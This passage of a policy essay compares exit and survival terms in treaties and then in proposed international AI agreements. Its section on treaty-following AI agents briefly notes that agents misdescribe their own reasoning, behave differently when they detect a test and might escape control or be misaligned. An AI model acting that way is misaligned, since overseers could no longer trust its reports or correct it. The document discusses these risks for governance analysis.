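| Agreement | Terms for leaving | What happened |
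|---|---|---|
| Energy Charter Treaty | A year's notice, then 20 more years of protection for existing investments | Most of the large European economies left |
| EU–Canada trade agreement | 180 days' notice, then 20 more years for existing investments once the investment chapter is in force | Tariff cuts took effect, but the investment chapter is still waiting for ratification |
| 1961 drug convention | Between 6 and 18 months' notice, depending on the date | Uruguay and Canada legalised cannabis and stayed in |
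| Paris Agreement | A year's notice, after an initial three years | The United States left twice |
| North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) | Six months' notice | The United States threatened to leave, and a new agreement replaced it in 2020 |
| United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) | Six months' notice; expires after 16 years unless all three countries extend it | The United States declined to extend it in 2026 |

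All six met serious opposition, including those that a government could leave within months.

### The Energy Charter Treaty

Western governments promoted the Energy Charter Treaty after the Soviet Union collapsed. Their companies wanted to invest in oil, gas and electricity further east, but feared that governments there would seize their assets or change the rules. Under the treaty, signed in 1994 and in force since 1998, a foreign investor can take a government to arbitration and claim compensation. If a country leaves, the survival clause preserves this right for another 20 years for investments made before it left.

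Few voters had heard of the Energy Charter Treaty until investors began to use it against rich democracies. The Swedish state energy company Vattenfall sued Germany over its decision to close nuclear power stations, and in 2021 two German companies sued the Netherlands over its plan to stop burning coal for electricity. Western European governments had accepted a clause protecting existing investments for 20 years after a country withdraws. They expected it to bind other countries and objected when it was applied to them, which fits Seip's remark that political actors want to tie other people's hands.

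France, Germany and Poland gave notice in December 2022 that they would leave the Energy Charter Treaty, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *The Energy Charter Treaty*. The Netherlands, Portugal, Spain, Britain and the EU followed in 2024, mainly because they thought the treaty protected fossil fuels too strongly, as Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *2024 in Review* (2025) explains. By May 2026, twelve European countries and the EU had left and six more had left or started to leave, according to CAN Europe's *Fresh wave of countries abandons Energy Charter Treaty* (2026), a press release from a network of climate campaign groups. Another twelve EU members were still in the treaty, although the same survival clause bound them.

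The survival clause probably affected when governments left more than whether they wanted to. It was meant to make leaving less attractive, but the 20 years begin only when a country's exit takes effect, so a government that expects to want to be free of the treaty has a reason to leave early. The treaty will stop binding France in December 2043. Ireland announced its exit in 2024 but gave notice only on 27 April 2026, according to the Energy Charter Secretariat's *Written notification of withdrawal from the Energy Charter Treaty* (2026), so the treaty will protect existing investments there until 2047.

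In June 2022 the parties agreed in principle on a reform that could also have freed governments sooner. It would have allowed the EU and Britain to end protection for existing fossil fuel investments after ten years, whereas leaving the treaty kept that protection in force for twenty. Governments had some reason to doubt that the reform would take effect, because three-quarters of the parties had to ratify it. Still, their choice suggests that many governments cared more about being seen to leave than about how soon their duties would end.

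EU members have tried to stop the survival clause from applying among themselves. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that the treaty's arbitration rules do not cover disputes between an EU member and an investor from another member. In 2024 the EU and most of its members signed a declaration that the survival clause did not cover such disputes either, and agreed on a separate treaty to confirm this. In its announcement, reproduced in 1848's *EU notifies exit from Energy Charter Treaty*, the European Commission describes both texts as reflecting the court's rulings. But several arbitration tribunals have rejected this reading, and it does not apply to investors from Britain, Switzerland or Japan.

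### Rockhopper v Italy

Italy banned oil and gas drilling within 12 miles of its coast in 2010, then exempted pending applications in 2012. In August 2014 the British company Rockhopper acquired an exploration permit for Ombrina Mare, an oilfield off the Abruzzo coast, through a purchase that cost about €36 million. The Italian parliament removed the exemption in 2015, and on 29 January 2016 the government refused to let Rockhopper start production.

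Italy had left the Energy Charter Treaty four weeks earlier, but the survival clause still protected the investment, and Rockhopper brought a claim in 2017. In August 2022 three arbitrators, one of them chosen by Italy, ordered the country to pay €190.7 million plus interest. They reasoned that Rockhopper had acquired a right to produce oil because the environment ministry had approved the project, and that Italy had expropriated that right. The *Decision on Annulment* (2025) of ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, recounts the case and quotes the arbitrators' insistence that the award was not a victory for either side in the environmental debate and settled only whether Italy owed compensation.

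The treaty let Italy keep the ban at a price, so it worked like an exit payment. The award is hard to defend as compensation for reliance, because it was more than five times what Rockhopper had paid. Its defenders can point out that courts often grant lost profits for breach of contract, but Rockhopper bought the permit four years after Italy had first banned drilling there. If fear of another ban had lowered the permit's price, the award compensated the company in full for a risk already reflected in what it paid.

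On 2 June 2025 an ICSID committee annulled the award because Charles Poncet, the arbitrator Rockhopper had chosen, had not disclosed that Italy prosecuted him in the 1990s. Italian courts had convicted Poncet of fabricating evidence and aiding perjury, but the country's highest court later set the convictions aside because the time limit had run out. The annulment was unrelated to whether the drilling ban broke the treaty. Campaigners continue to cite the case, and CAN Europe's press release mentions the €190 million award but not the annulment.

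AJ Bell's *Rockhopper Exploration swings to loss after 2025 arbitration blow* reports that Rockhopper expected an insurance payout of €31 million and filed a new arbitration claim against Italy in September 2025. By April 2026 a new tribunal was in place under Meg Kinnear, a former head of ICSID. According to IISD's *New Tribunal Constituted for Rockhopper v. Italy Resubmission* (2026), a ruling against Italy could expose other countries that phase out fossil fuels to large claims. Italy has held two general elections since parliament removed the exemption in 2015, and Italians still do not know what the ban will cost.

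Such claims often fail. In July 2026 another tribunal rejected every claim the British company Ascent Resources had brought against Slovenia and ordered Ascent to pay Slovenia €3 million, according to Transnational Dispute Management's *Ascent Resources plc* (2026).

A survival clause can be much narrower. When NAFTA ended in July 2020, its successor gave existing investors three more years to bring claims. Six months later Joe Biden, on his first day as president, cancelled the permit for the Keystone XL oil pipeline, and its Canadian owner claimed more than $15 billion. A tribunal dismissed the claim in 2024 because the extra three years covered only breaches that had happened before NAFTA ended. A newly elected government could therefore change policy without compensating investors under NAFTA, which the clause in the Energy Charter Treaty does not allow.

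### Investor arbitration and the EU–Canada agreement

Investors can sue governments under more than 2,600 trade and investment agreements, according to *ISDS vs. the Climate* (Perrone, Sullivan and Changoe, 2026), a report for campaign groups that want to abolish the system. The report argues that the threat of a claim is often enough to make a government weaken a policy. This effect, known as regulatory chill, is hard to measure because governments rarely admit to it. In 2017, for example, a Canadian oil company warned France's highest administrative court that a bill to phase out oil production would breach the Energy Charter Treaty. The final law was weaker than the first draft, but nobody can show that the warning was the reason.

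Supporters of investor arbitration argue that it makes a government's promises to investors more credible. A company that builds a power station cannot move it if the next government changes the rules, so it may demand a higher return or not build at all. If investors distrust a country's courts, the country can offer them arbitration instead. This argument is weaker for agreements between countries such as Canada and Germany, whose courts are already reliable.

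Most investment treaties have never become an election issue, although many contain survival clauses that keep their protections in force for ten years or more after termination. Opposition tends to follow large claims by investors. Ecuador, which had lost several expensive cases, banned most investor arbitration in its 2008 constitution and ended its remaining investment treaties in 2017. When a later government asked voters in April 2024 to allow arbitration again, about 65% voted no. The opponents of arbitration had also bound a future government, which could not offer it to investors despite wanting to.

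CETA, the trade agreement between the EU and Canada, binds future governments for longer on investment than on tariffs. Either side can end the tariff cuts on 180 days' notice, but the investment chapter, once in force, would protect existing investments for 20 years after termination. Most of the organised opposition concerned investors' right to sue governments. In 2016 the negotiators responded by replacing arbitrators chosen for each case with a permanent tribunal and an appeal body. Even so, the parliament of Wallonia, Belgium's French-speaking region, held up the signing that October until it won further assurances.

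The tariff cuts have applied since September 2017, but the investment chapter cannot take effect until every EU country has ratified it. Ireland's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the country could not ratify without changing its arbitration law, because Irish courts would otherwise have had to enforce the tribunal's awards almost automatically. In May 2026 the Irish government was still trying to pass a bill to change that law, while campaigners complained that the government was exposing Ireland to new investor claims just as it left the Energy Charter Treaty.

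CETA's tightly binding investment chapter therefore met more resistance than the loosely binding part, as critics of entrenchment would expect. But the chapter also gives foreign companies a right that local ones lack, and lets a tribunal rule on public policy. Campaigners talked mostly about these features, and the German survey experiment on trade disputes found that they matter to voters. A 20-year tariff agreement with no tribunal would better test whether duration itself provokes resistance, but governments rarely sign one.

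### From NAFTA to an agreement that expires

NAFTA, which took effect in 1994, had no end date and let any of its three members leave on six months' notice. Its opponents still campaigned against it for a quarter of a century, and by 2016 both main US presidential candidates wanted to renegotiate it. Brookings' commentary *USMCA review reviewed* (2026) suggests that one reason was neglect. After narrowly approving the agreement, Congress paid little attention to it except when disputes arose, so nobody had to defend or update it.

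Donald Trump's first administration wanted NAFTA's replacement to expire after five years unless the members renewed it. Canada, Mexico and much of American business objected that companies would not invest under such uncertainty. The compromise was a 16-year term with a joint review in the sixth year. If all three leaders confirm in writing that they want an extension, a new 16-year term begins. Otherwise the members meet every year until they agree to extend it or the term ends.

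This design fits Jefferson's principle, since the agreement lapses unless the living renew it, and its term is three years shorter than his limit. The USMCA also began with much broader consent than NAFTA. The House of Representatives approved NAFTA by 234 votes to 200 in 1993, and approved the USMCA by 385 to 41 in 2019, a majority well above two-thirds. Stronger labour rules won over many Democrats, so the expiry date alone does not explain the difference.

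At the first review, on 1 July 2026, Canada and Mexico agreed to extend the agreement, but the United States refused. The American trade representative said that his country would keep negotiating over the agreement's "shortcomings" and its trade deficits (quoted in Thompson Hine, *USTR Issues Statement on Status of USMCA Review*, 2026). The agreement continues until 2036, and the members can still extend it at any time (White & Case, *USMCA 2026 Joint Review*).

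Brookings says the USMCA's reviews are meant to provide "recurring legitimacy". It considers the first one a procedural success, though it thinks the governments wasted much of it by mixing in tariffs, migration and drug smuggling. That may be too generous to the mechanism. A government that refuses to extend the agreement keeps all the benefits for another ten years, while its partners are left unsure whether the agreement will last. This gives the most leverage to the country that depends least on the others, and the United States used it. *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact* (Percival, 2026) reports that Canada walked out of trade talks in August and that Washington then put tariffs on billions of dollars of Canadian goods. By early December, the American negotiator was hoping for an interim deal at the G20 summit, according to *Greer Says Interim U.S.-Canada-Mexico Trade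 Deal Could Be Reached at G20* (EconoTimes, 2026).

The refusal is also poor evidence about successors, because Trump himself had signed the agreement. A regular review gives later voters a say only if the people they elect control the decision. Voters elected a Democratic Congress in November 2026, but the president must give the written confirmation. American law requires the trade representative to consult Congress before each review but does not let Congress extend the agreement.

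### Breaking the drug conventions and staying in

Uruguay legalised cannabis in December 2013, more than four years before Canada, and both remain parties to the 1961 convention. Either could have left with at most 18 months' notice, so the exit clause does not explain why they stayed.

Both governments had reason to stay in the convention, because it also governs the trade in medical opioids and cooperation against heroin smuggling, which neither wanted to give up. Breaking one rule did neither government serious harm, although the International Narcotics Control Board can criticise a country and in theory recommend an embargo on its drug trade. Uruguay also argued that its human rights obligations came before its duties under the drug treaties.

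Uruguay's decision to legalise despite the treaty came from its government rather than from voters. Polls at the time found that around 60% of Uruguayans opposed legalisation, but the government went ahead because it thought a legal market would take business from drug gangs.

Bolivia dealt with a similar conflict lawfully. The convention required it to stop people chewing coca leaf, a long-standing custom in the Andes. After failing to get the rule amended, Bolivia left the convention at the start of 2012 and rejoined a year later with a reservation that exempted coca chewing. Blocking the reservation would have required objections from one-third of the parties, or more than 60 countries, but only 15 objected.

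Bolivia's approach of leaving the convention and rejoining on new terms is better for treaty partners than Canada's open breach, since everyone knows which duties Bolivia accepts. Bolivia could do this only because the convention allows exit. If a treaty has no exit clause, a country that wants to change one rule doesn't have this option and is more tempted to breach the treaty openly. The drug conventions are hard to amend, and the board that monitors them has little power, so governments that disagree with one rule have mostly broken it and stayed. Uruguay and Canada did this, so counting withdrawals would miss their resistance.

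### American exits from loose commitments

The United States has left several arrangements that barely constrained it, including the Paris Agreement, which lets each country set its own targets. It rejoined that agreement in February 2021 but left again in January 2026. That month Trump also ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies, including the 1992 climate convention under which the Paris Agreement was adopted.

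The number makes the withdrawal look larger than it was. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) reports that the United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations and that only a handful of them, including the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, were on the list. Most of the other non-UN bodies on the list were forums, funds and programmes. A few of the UN bodies, such as the UN University, do not have states as members, so the United States had no membership to give up. The administration kept its seat in the UN itself, where it has a veto, and in the World Bank, where it has the largest vote.

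Still, these exits are the clearest evidence that a commitment can provoke backlash without binding future governments, because opponents can present it as a loss of control anyway. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the bodies wasteful, badly run or a threat to American sovereignty, although many of them could not require the United States to do anything.

The exits also did not follow a clear public demand. The legal website Just Security reviewed polls and found that in early 2025 more Americans disapproved than approved of leaving the Paris Agreement and the World Health Organization. But Republicans and Democrats differed sharply, and a president who answers mainly to one party may not need majority support for leaving.

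Commitments that are easy to leave also cause problems. The United States announced its departure from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, in 1983, returned in 2003, left again in 2018, returned in 2023, and is due to leave for a third time on 31 December 2026. Every new American government has been free to reverse its predecessor's decision, as critics of entrenchment would want. But UNESCO cannot count on American money or participation beyond the next election, which is the problem defenders of precommitment describe.

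### How often states leave, and what it costs them

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas have compiled the fullest record of exits from international organisations. They searched news archives and found 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide. The number has not risen over time, even though there are far more organisations to leave. By some counts, governments carry out only about one in ten of their threats to withdraw. About half of the countries that leave later return.

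They interpret most withdrawals as hard bargaining. A government first tries to change an organisation from inside, by voting, lobbying or withholding money, and leaves when that fails. Countries are more likely to leave when their preferences have diverged from other members' and when their power is declining, since they expect less influence later. Populism and nationalism do not consistently predict withdrawal in their data, although political scientists still argue about nationalism. One exit rarely sets off others, but it can when the country is powerful. After Britain left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, eight other countries followed within five years.

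They also found that countries are no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement, which counts against the view that strong institutions provoke their members into leaving. That view is close to the critics' prediction, but tough enforcement is different from rules that make it hard to leave. Most of the organisations require six months' to a year's notice, so the data contain little variation in how hard it is to leave, and almost nothing as strict as a 20-year survival clause.

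Leaving a treaty hurts a country even when the treaty imposes no penalty. In *Exit from International Organizations*, an earlier summary of their research, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) report that political risk firms are more likely to downgrade countries that leave, and that these countries are less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. In *Damaged Relations*, Averell Schmidt measured the effect on later treaties. From 1945 to 2010, states ratified multilateral treaties 74,255 times and unilaterally left one only 572 times, or about once for every 130 ratifications. Schmidt studied the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty. He compared how often the remaining members ratified other agreements with that state before and after it left, then compared that change with the change among countries outside the treaty. The members ratified 7.9% fewer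 agreements with the state over the next seven years, while countries outside the treaty did not react in the same way.

The effect was larger when the exit attracted more attention, and it spread to other subjects only when the treaty concerned security or economics. This fits the argument that a promise to a partner matters, because the countries that had relied on the promise responded most strongly. But part of the drop might have happened anyway, if countries leave when their preferences have already drifted away from the other members'. Schmidt reasons that such a drift would usually show up before the withdrawal was announced. This is a sensible check, but it cannot rule out a change of government that caused both the withdrawal and the drop.

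A drop of 7.9% is noticeable but would not stop a government determined to leave. It also means that even a new government that gives proper notice and owes nothing under the treaty will find some of its partners less willing to sign the next one. That weakens the case for adding a large exit payment to a treaty whose members deal with one another often, because they can already respond in other ways.

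### Why contested treaties are the hardest to leave

The British food agreement has strict exit terms because the EU expected a later government to leave. Any comparison between treaties faces the same problem, since expectations about withdrawal can shape the exit terms.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 50 of 100 treaties concern contested subjects. A contested treaty has a 30% chance of backlash and an uncontested one a 5% chance, whatever the exit terms. Governments put strict exit terms on 40 of the contested treaties and 10 of the others.

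| Exit terms | Contested treaties | Uncontested treaties | Expected cases of backlash | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40 | 10 | 12.5 | 25% |
| Easy | 10 | 40 | 5 | 10% |

Treaties with strict terms suffer backlash two and a half times as often, although the terms cause none of it.

The comparison can also be biased in the opposite direction, making strict terms look safer than they are. A government that expects opposition may refuse to sign a strict treaty or insist on an easy exit, as the United States did when it asked for a five-year limit on the new North American agreement. The countries that accept strict terms would then be the ones whose voters mind least. Strict terms also keep some unhappy members from leaving, so counting exits understates opposition.

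The most useful comparisons therefore hold the subject or the terms constant. All members of the Energy Charter Treaty accepted the same survival clause, yet some left and others stayed, so something besides the clause must explain the difference. In North America the subject stayed the same while the terms changed, and the United States was dissatisfied with an agreement that had no expiry date and also with one that did. These comparisons make it unlikely that exit terms are the main cause of opposition, though they do not show that strict terms are harmless. Opposition seems to depend more on what a treaty requires, whom it benefits and whether a politician takes up the cause. Exit terms more clearly affect what opponents do next, such as leaving early so that the 20-year survival period starts sooner, or breaking a single rule because they cannot amend it.

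## What proposed AI agreements would fix and for how long

As of early December 2026, no government had accepted a binding limit on how capable AI may become. The terms for leaving such an agreement exist only in researchers' drafts, which governments would rewrite in negotiation. The drafters think such an agreement could prevent human extinction, but they differ widely on how hard it should be to leave.

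### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The United States and China have discussed AI risk several times but have written little down. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said both countries should keep AI under human control. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included that agreement. These remarks are too vague to bind anyone, and the next American president can drop them without giving notice.

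On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. If the proposed compact resembles the UN's 2018 compact on migration, which is not legally binding, later governments could ignore it without breaking international law. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a binding treaty, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no limit on how powerful AI may become. A party can leave it on about three months' notice.

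The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, has described how the United States and China might reach a ban. In MIRI's *Summary* of the draft agreement, the two countries first pledge not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure. They then open secure channels between officials, notify each other of major training runs and test inspection methods together before signing binding limits. The incident channel announced in September belongs among the early steps. This staged approach would also give voters a chance to object, since several elections would probably take place before anything became hard to reverse.

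### A ban with no end date

The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Some models released by 2025 exceeded that limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose training took about four times as many operations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research on more capable general-purpose AI, though people could go on using existing systems.

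Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration, and the drafters think the halt may need to last for decades. Under Article XIV, only an Executive Council could amend the agreement, with every member's consent. The first members would be the United States and China. Other parties could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the council would not have to adopt their suggestions. A technical body could change details such as the training limit, subject to the council's veto.

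If Brazilians elected a government that wanted looser limits, it could only ask for them. A new American president would have more influence but would still need China's consent. Scher and colleagues see this as an advantage because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. But the same rule lets two governments, one of which does not face competitive elections, rewrite the duties of every other party. Bavaria's constitutional court objected to a much milder arrangement among German states.

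*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spreads this power more widely. All parties vote on the budget and overall policy. The fifteen-member council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected for two years. It takes most decisions by majority, and ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to change the training limit. Later governments could relax the rules more easily under this version, but they could also be bound by stricter rules they had voted against.

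The agreement's coverage could also grow. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability to a third every year. The threshold for monitoring a cluster would have to fall equally fast to give the same protection. By MIRI's figures, the initial threshold of 16 H100s has the power of roughly 50 to 160 home computers. After four years at that rate, the threshold would be 81 times lower, between half a home computer and two. The agreement's restrictions on research should slow the improvement in algorithms, and the drafters think that monitoring home computers would be wrong and perhaps impossible. But a parliament that ratified the agreement to control large data centres could not be sure what a later council would want to control.

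A party may leave on twelve months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording taken from arms control treaties. Each state judges this for itself, so nobody could stop a new government from invoking the clause. But the wording suits a government that fears a rival's secret project much better than one elected after arguing that the danger was exaggerated. The second government would have to present its change of policy as an emergency.

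A country would also gain very little by leaving. During the notice period it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If credible evidence later showed that it was working towards superintelligence, the remaining parties could still take "Protective Actions" against it, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. This works like a survival clause with no end date. Voters could take their country out of the agreement, but it still could not resume AI development, which is presumably what they had voted for.

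An attack on a state that had left the agreement would be legally doubtful. The drafters rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but many lawyers think this right does not cover a danger that is not yet imminent. The Charter also prevails over other treaties.

The drafters have little confidence in the particular withdrawal terms and expect governments to negotiate hard over them. They acknowledge that the duty to give up chips goes beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties. They also doubt that barriers to exit always work, since the threat of sanctions did not keep North Korea in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The annotated version is meant as an illustration, and its writers admit that they are not well versed in international law.

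### Five years, then a decision

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that China and the NATO countries sign an agreement with a similar limit on computing power, but it would last only five years at first. During that time a new organisation would propose the conditions under which governments could safely raise the limit. These would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end of the fifth year, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

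Finke would set the conditions later because nobody can yet specify how much progress in safety would be enough. The model is the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, under which governments first committed themselves to research and agreed on cuts afterwards. Unlike those cuts, the limits on AI would apply from the start.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
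| Who can loosen the limits | The Executive Council, unanimously | The parties, by accepting the new organisation's conditions |
| If they cannot agree | The limits stay | The agreement ends |
| Notice to leave | Twelve months | Four months |
| Duties on leaving | Give up large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment | None proposed |

The most important difference is what happens if governments disagree. Under the first draft, either the United States or China could keep the limits in place indefinitely. Under the second, any party could apparently end them after five years by rejecting both the proposed conditions and an extension. Finke suggests that the parties could instead name a smaller group whose agreement would be enough, which would make the limits more secure but give the other parties less control.

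The disadvantage of a fixed term is that everyone knows when it ends. If the agreement began in January 2028, the decision on whether to renew it would fall in January 2033, when the winner of the 2032 American election takes office. AI companies that expected it to lapse could spend 2032 preparing to expand, and could lobby both the outgoing and incoming administrations.

The four-month notice period is based on an estimate of how fast a rival outside the agreement could catch up. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, and a party should be able to leave in time to stay ahead. If no outside country could build frontier AI, Finke would include no withdrawal clause at all, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. No party could leave that treaty before the end of 1936. Japan gave the required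 two years' notice in December 1934, which under the treaty's terms ended the treaty for everyone. An AI agreement without a withdrawal clause would bind a new government for at most five years before the first decision, close to Hohnerlein's reference point of one parliamentary term. Such a limit is much easier to defend than a halt of unlimited length, even one with a formal right to leave.

### Public consent as a condition

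The best-known call for a ban, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, proposes prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, released the statement on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The statement has received more than 71,000 signatures, according to its official page.

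Public support is a condition only for lifting the ban. A government could impose the ban without public support, but its successors would need the agreement of both scientists and the public to end it. The symmetry that Rappaport and McGinnis recommend would require strong public support to impose the ban too. Scientists would also have a veto over the electorate, because the ban would stay if voters elected a government that promised to lift it while most scientists still thought this dangerous. The statement does not define buy-in, which could mean a referendum in every country or a good result in an opinion poll, and it is unclear how anyone would establish it in China.

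In a 2026 version of their paper, Scher and colleagues present their draft as an example of what such a prohibition could look like in practice. Under Article XIV, the council could lift the ban against the wishes of most voters, or keep it long after most voters wanted it gone. The conditions Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting it include scientific consensus but not public support.

Polls suggest that strict limits would begin with majority support in the United States and Britain, though Finke notes that data for most other countries are sparse. The Future of Life Institute released a poll of about 2,000 American adults along with its statement. According to Futurism's *Steves Unite*, only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development, 73% wanted robust regulation, and about 64% wanted proof of safety before anyone develops superhuman AI. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed more than 2,000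 British adults for the campaign group ControlAI, and Time reported that 60% favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans.

Campaigners for restrictions commissioned both polls, and these results concern regulation in general, not treaties. No published poll seems to describe an AI agreement along with its exit terms. This omission could matter a lot, because an American who wants superintelligence banned may still object to a rule that lets China stop the United States from lifting the ban. Pollsters could usefully describe that rule and ask whether a new president should have to obey it.

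### Commitments built into machines

Every treaty so far has depended on officials whom a new government could order to break it. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes something different. A state would build its AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, to follow its instructions except where an action would breach a particular treaty. In one version, an agent would go through four steps before acting:

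1. It checks whether its goal or plan might breach a provision of the treaty.
2. It works out what the provision means, if necessary by consulting the rulings of a tribunal.
3. It estimates how likely the action is to be a breach.
4. It refuses to act if the risk is higher than the treaty allows.

The proposed agreements are meant to make promises believable with fewer intrusive inspections. If two countries agreed that none of their AI agents would attack the other's power grid, each would have less reason to worry about what the other's officials might order. The paper suggests that states could also make "nearly irrevocable commitments" to share the benefits of AI with countries that have fallen behind.

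The paper accepts that today's agents are not reliable enough for this. They sometimes misdescribe their own reasoning or behave differently when they detect a test. A hostile state could also plant false evidence online about how governments interpret the treaty. Progress on these problems would make such commitments more practical and the question of how to reverse them more urgent.

Formally, little would change. *Treaty-Following AI* leaves open when such treaties should allow withdrawal, but it assumes a state can halt its own agents at any time. A new government could give notice under the exit clause and then retrain the agents or replace them with human staff. This might be slow and expensive if agents did most of the government's work, but so is reversing many other policies.

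Treaty override would change much more. Agents built to follow Germany's tax treaty with Turkey would have refused to apply the 2003 law that overrode it, at least if they judged the law to be a breach. The law could not have had any effect until parliament got the agents retrained or the government left the treaty.

Parliament keeps more freedom if a country's AI agents follow a statute that implements the treaty, because it can change their behaviour by amending the statute. It can't do this if the agents follow the treaty directly. The paper suggests that following the treaty directly may often be appropriate, even in dualist countries such as Britain. This would give a treaty more practical force inside the country than British or German law gives it now, without a constitutional amendment.

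The commitment would become harder to revise than any earlier treaty if the state lost control of its own agents. The paper raises the possibility of locking certified models against changes, or of having agents that do AI research ensure that later models follow the same treaty. It notes that the second option might require giving the agents more authority than most states would accept, and could be dangerous if the agents were misaligned. Scher and colleagues describe cruder hardware versions but leave them out of their own draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chip clusters, or chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences. A country that left could then find its computers useless, whatever its voters or courts had decided.

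*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that commitments made through AI can prevent recourse when the stakes are high and enable extortion. Suppose a treaty forbids cyberattacks on foreign data centres, and a developer in a country outside the treaty loses control of a dangerous system. Every party might want its agents to shut the system down, but the agents might all refuse. Human officials, however, could break the rule and answer for it afterwards.

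Two provisions would remove most of the danger to later voters. The treaty should require the agents to stop following it on the day a lawful exit takes effect, and each state should keep its own means of switching them off. *Treaty-Following AI* also proposes a tribunal whose rulings could update how agents read the treaty, so that they are not tied to the text as it was understood when it was written. But voters cannot easily correct a tribunal either, and Grimm's criticism of the European Court of Justice would apply with more force, because agents would carry out each new interpretation automatically.

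### Two hypothetical agreements

The two agreements below are invented. To make them comparable, each lasts ten years, each country's legislature has approved it by a two-thirds vote, and an independent panel reviews it in the fifth year.

- Hypothetical A, the ban: forty countries, including the United States and China, forbid AI systems from designing and training more capable successors without human approval. A party can leave on twelve months' notice.
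- Hypothetical B, the joint project: five democracies develop advanced AI together, and each contributes €2 billion a year. A party can leave at any time but must pay all its remaining contributions.

The ban is meant to protect people everywhere from a loss of control over AI. If that danger is real, the ban is a constitutional treaty in Hohnerlein's sense, while the joint project is a cooperative one. The project's members may have good reasons to want their own AI, but a country could reasonably decline to join and instead buy AI from private companies or spend the money on hospitals.

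Although the votes were the same size, the legislatures consented to different things. Those that approved the ban knew roughly what they were forbidding, while those that approved the project accepted a budget and a general purpose and left its managers to decide later what to build. A voter who objects to a system the project develops in its seventh year will have had no say over it.

A later government can lift the ban, and developers can then resume roughly where they stopped, although nobody can recover the lost time. Members of the joint project cannot recover the money they have spent. If the project produces a dangerous system and the methods leak, no later government can take the knowledge back, so the project could bind later voters even after every member had left.

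An American or Chinese exit from the ban could endanger people who have no vote in either country, so there is good reason to make both countries wait a year before leaving. The same wait is harder to justify for a small country with no large data centres. When a member leaves the joint project, the other four can continue on a smaller scale, and their loss is mainly financial.

The exit payment should therefore match that loss. A country that left after four years would owe six more contributions, or €12 billion. If the project had by then signed contracts for computers and electricity worth €15 billion, the country's one-fifth share would be €3 billion, and the other €9 billion would mostly serve to deter it from leaving. The payment in the UK–EU food agreement is easier to defend because it depends on actual costs. The other members could object that they would never have started with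 only four countries. That might justify a higher payment in the first year or two, but not the full remaining budget regardless of what they had lost.

The fifth-year review matters most for the ban. If it finds that the danger was smaller than expected, the main reason for binding anyone is gone, and governments should loosen the ban or let it end early. If the review finds that the joint project spent its money badly, that is a reason to let members leave easily. By then, however, the project will employ researchers and own laboratories in several countries, and their supporters will press governments to continue.

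The case for entrenching the ban is stronger because lifting it would restore most of the choices it removed, while one powerful country's exit could take those choices away from everyone. This supports requiring a long notice period, and perhaps a supermajority vote, before a country can leave, but not making the ban impossible to end.

Evidence that the forbidden systems are not especially dangerous could defeat the case for the ban. The ban would also lose its justification if it did not work, for example because a country outside it carried on with the same research or because inspectors could not detect the work. AI agents already do much of the leading developers' research, so the parties would struggle to define where assistance ends and the design of a successor begins. Too broad a definition would block useful safety research, and leaving the definition to a technical body would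 give that body power over policy.

The way governments enforce the ban could also make it much harder to reverse. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled existing AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. This would give other countries more time to stop one that cheated, but a majority that voted to lift the ban would also have to wait that long for the technology. Their draft lets chips and factories continue under supervision, which is better for later voters. A rule that ends the ban unless governments renew it is also better for those voters than one that lets a single government block its repeal.

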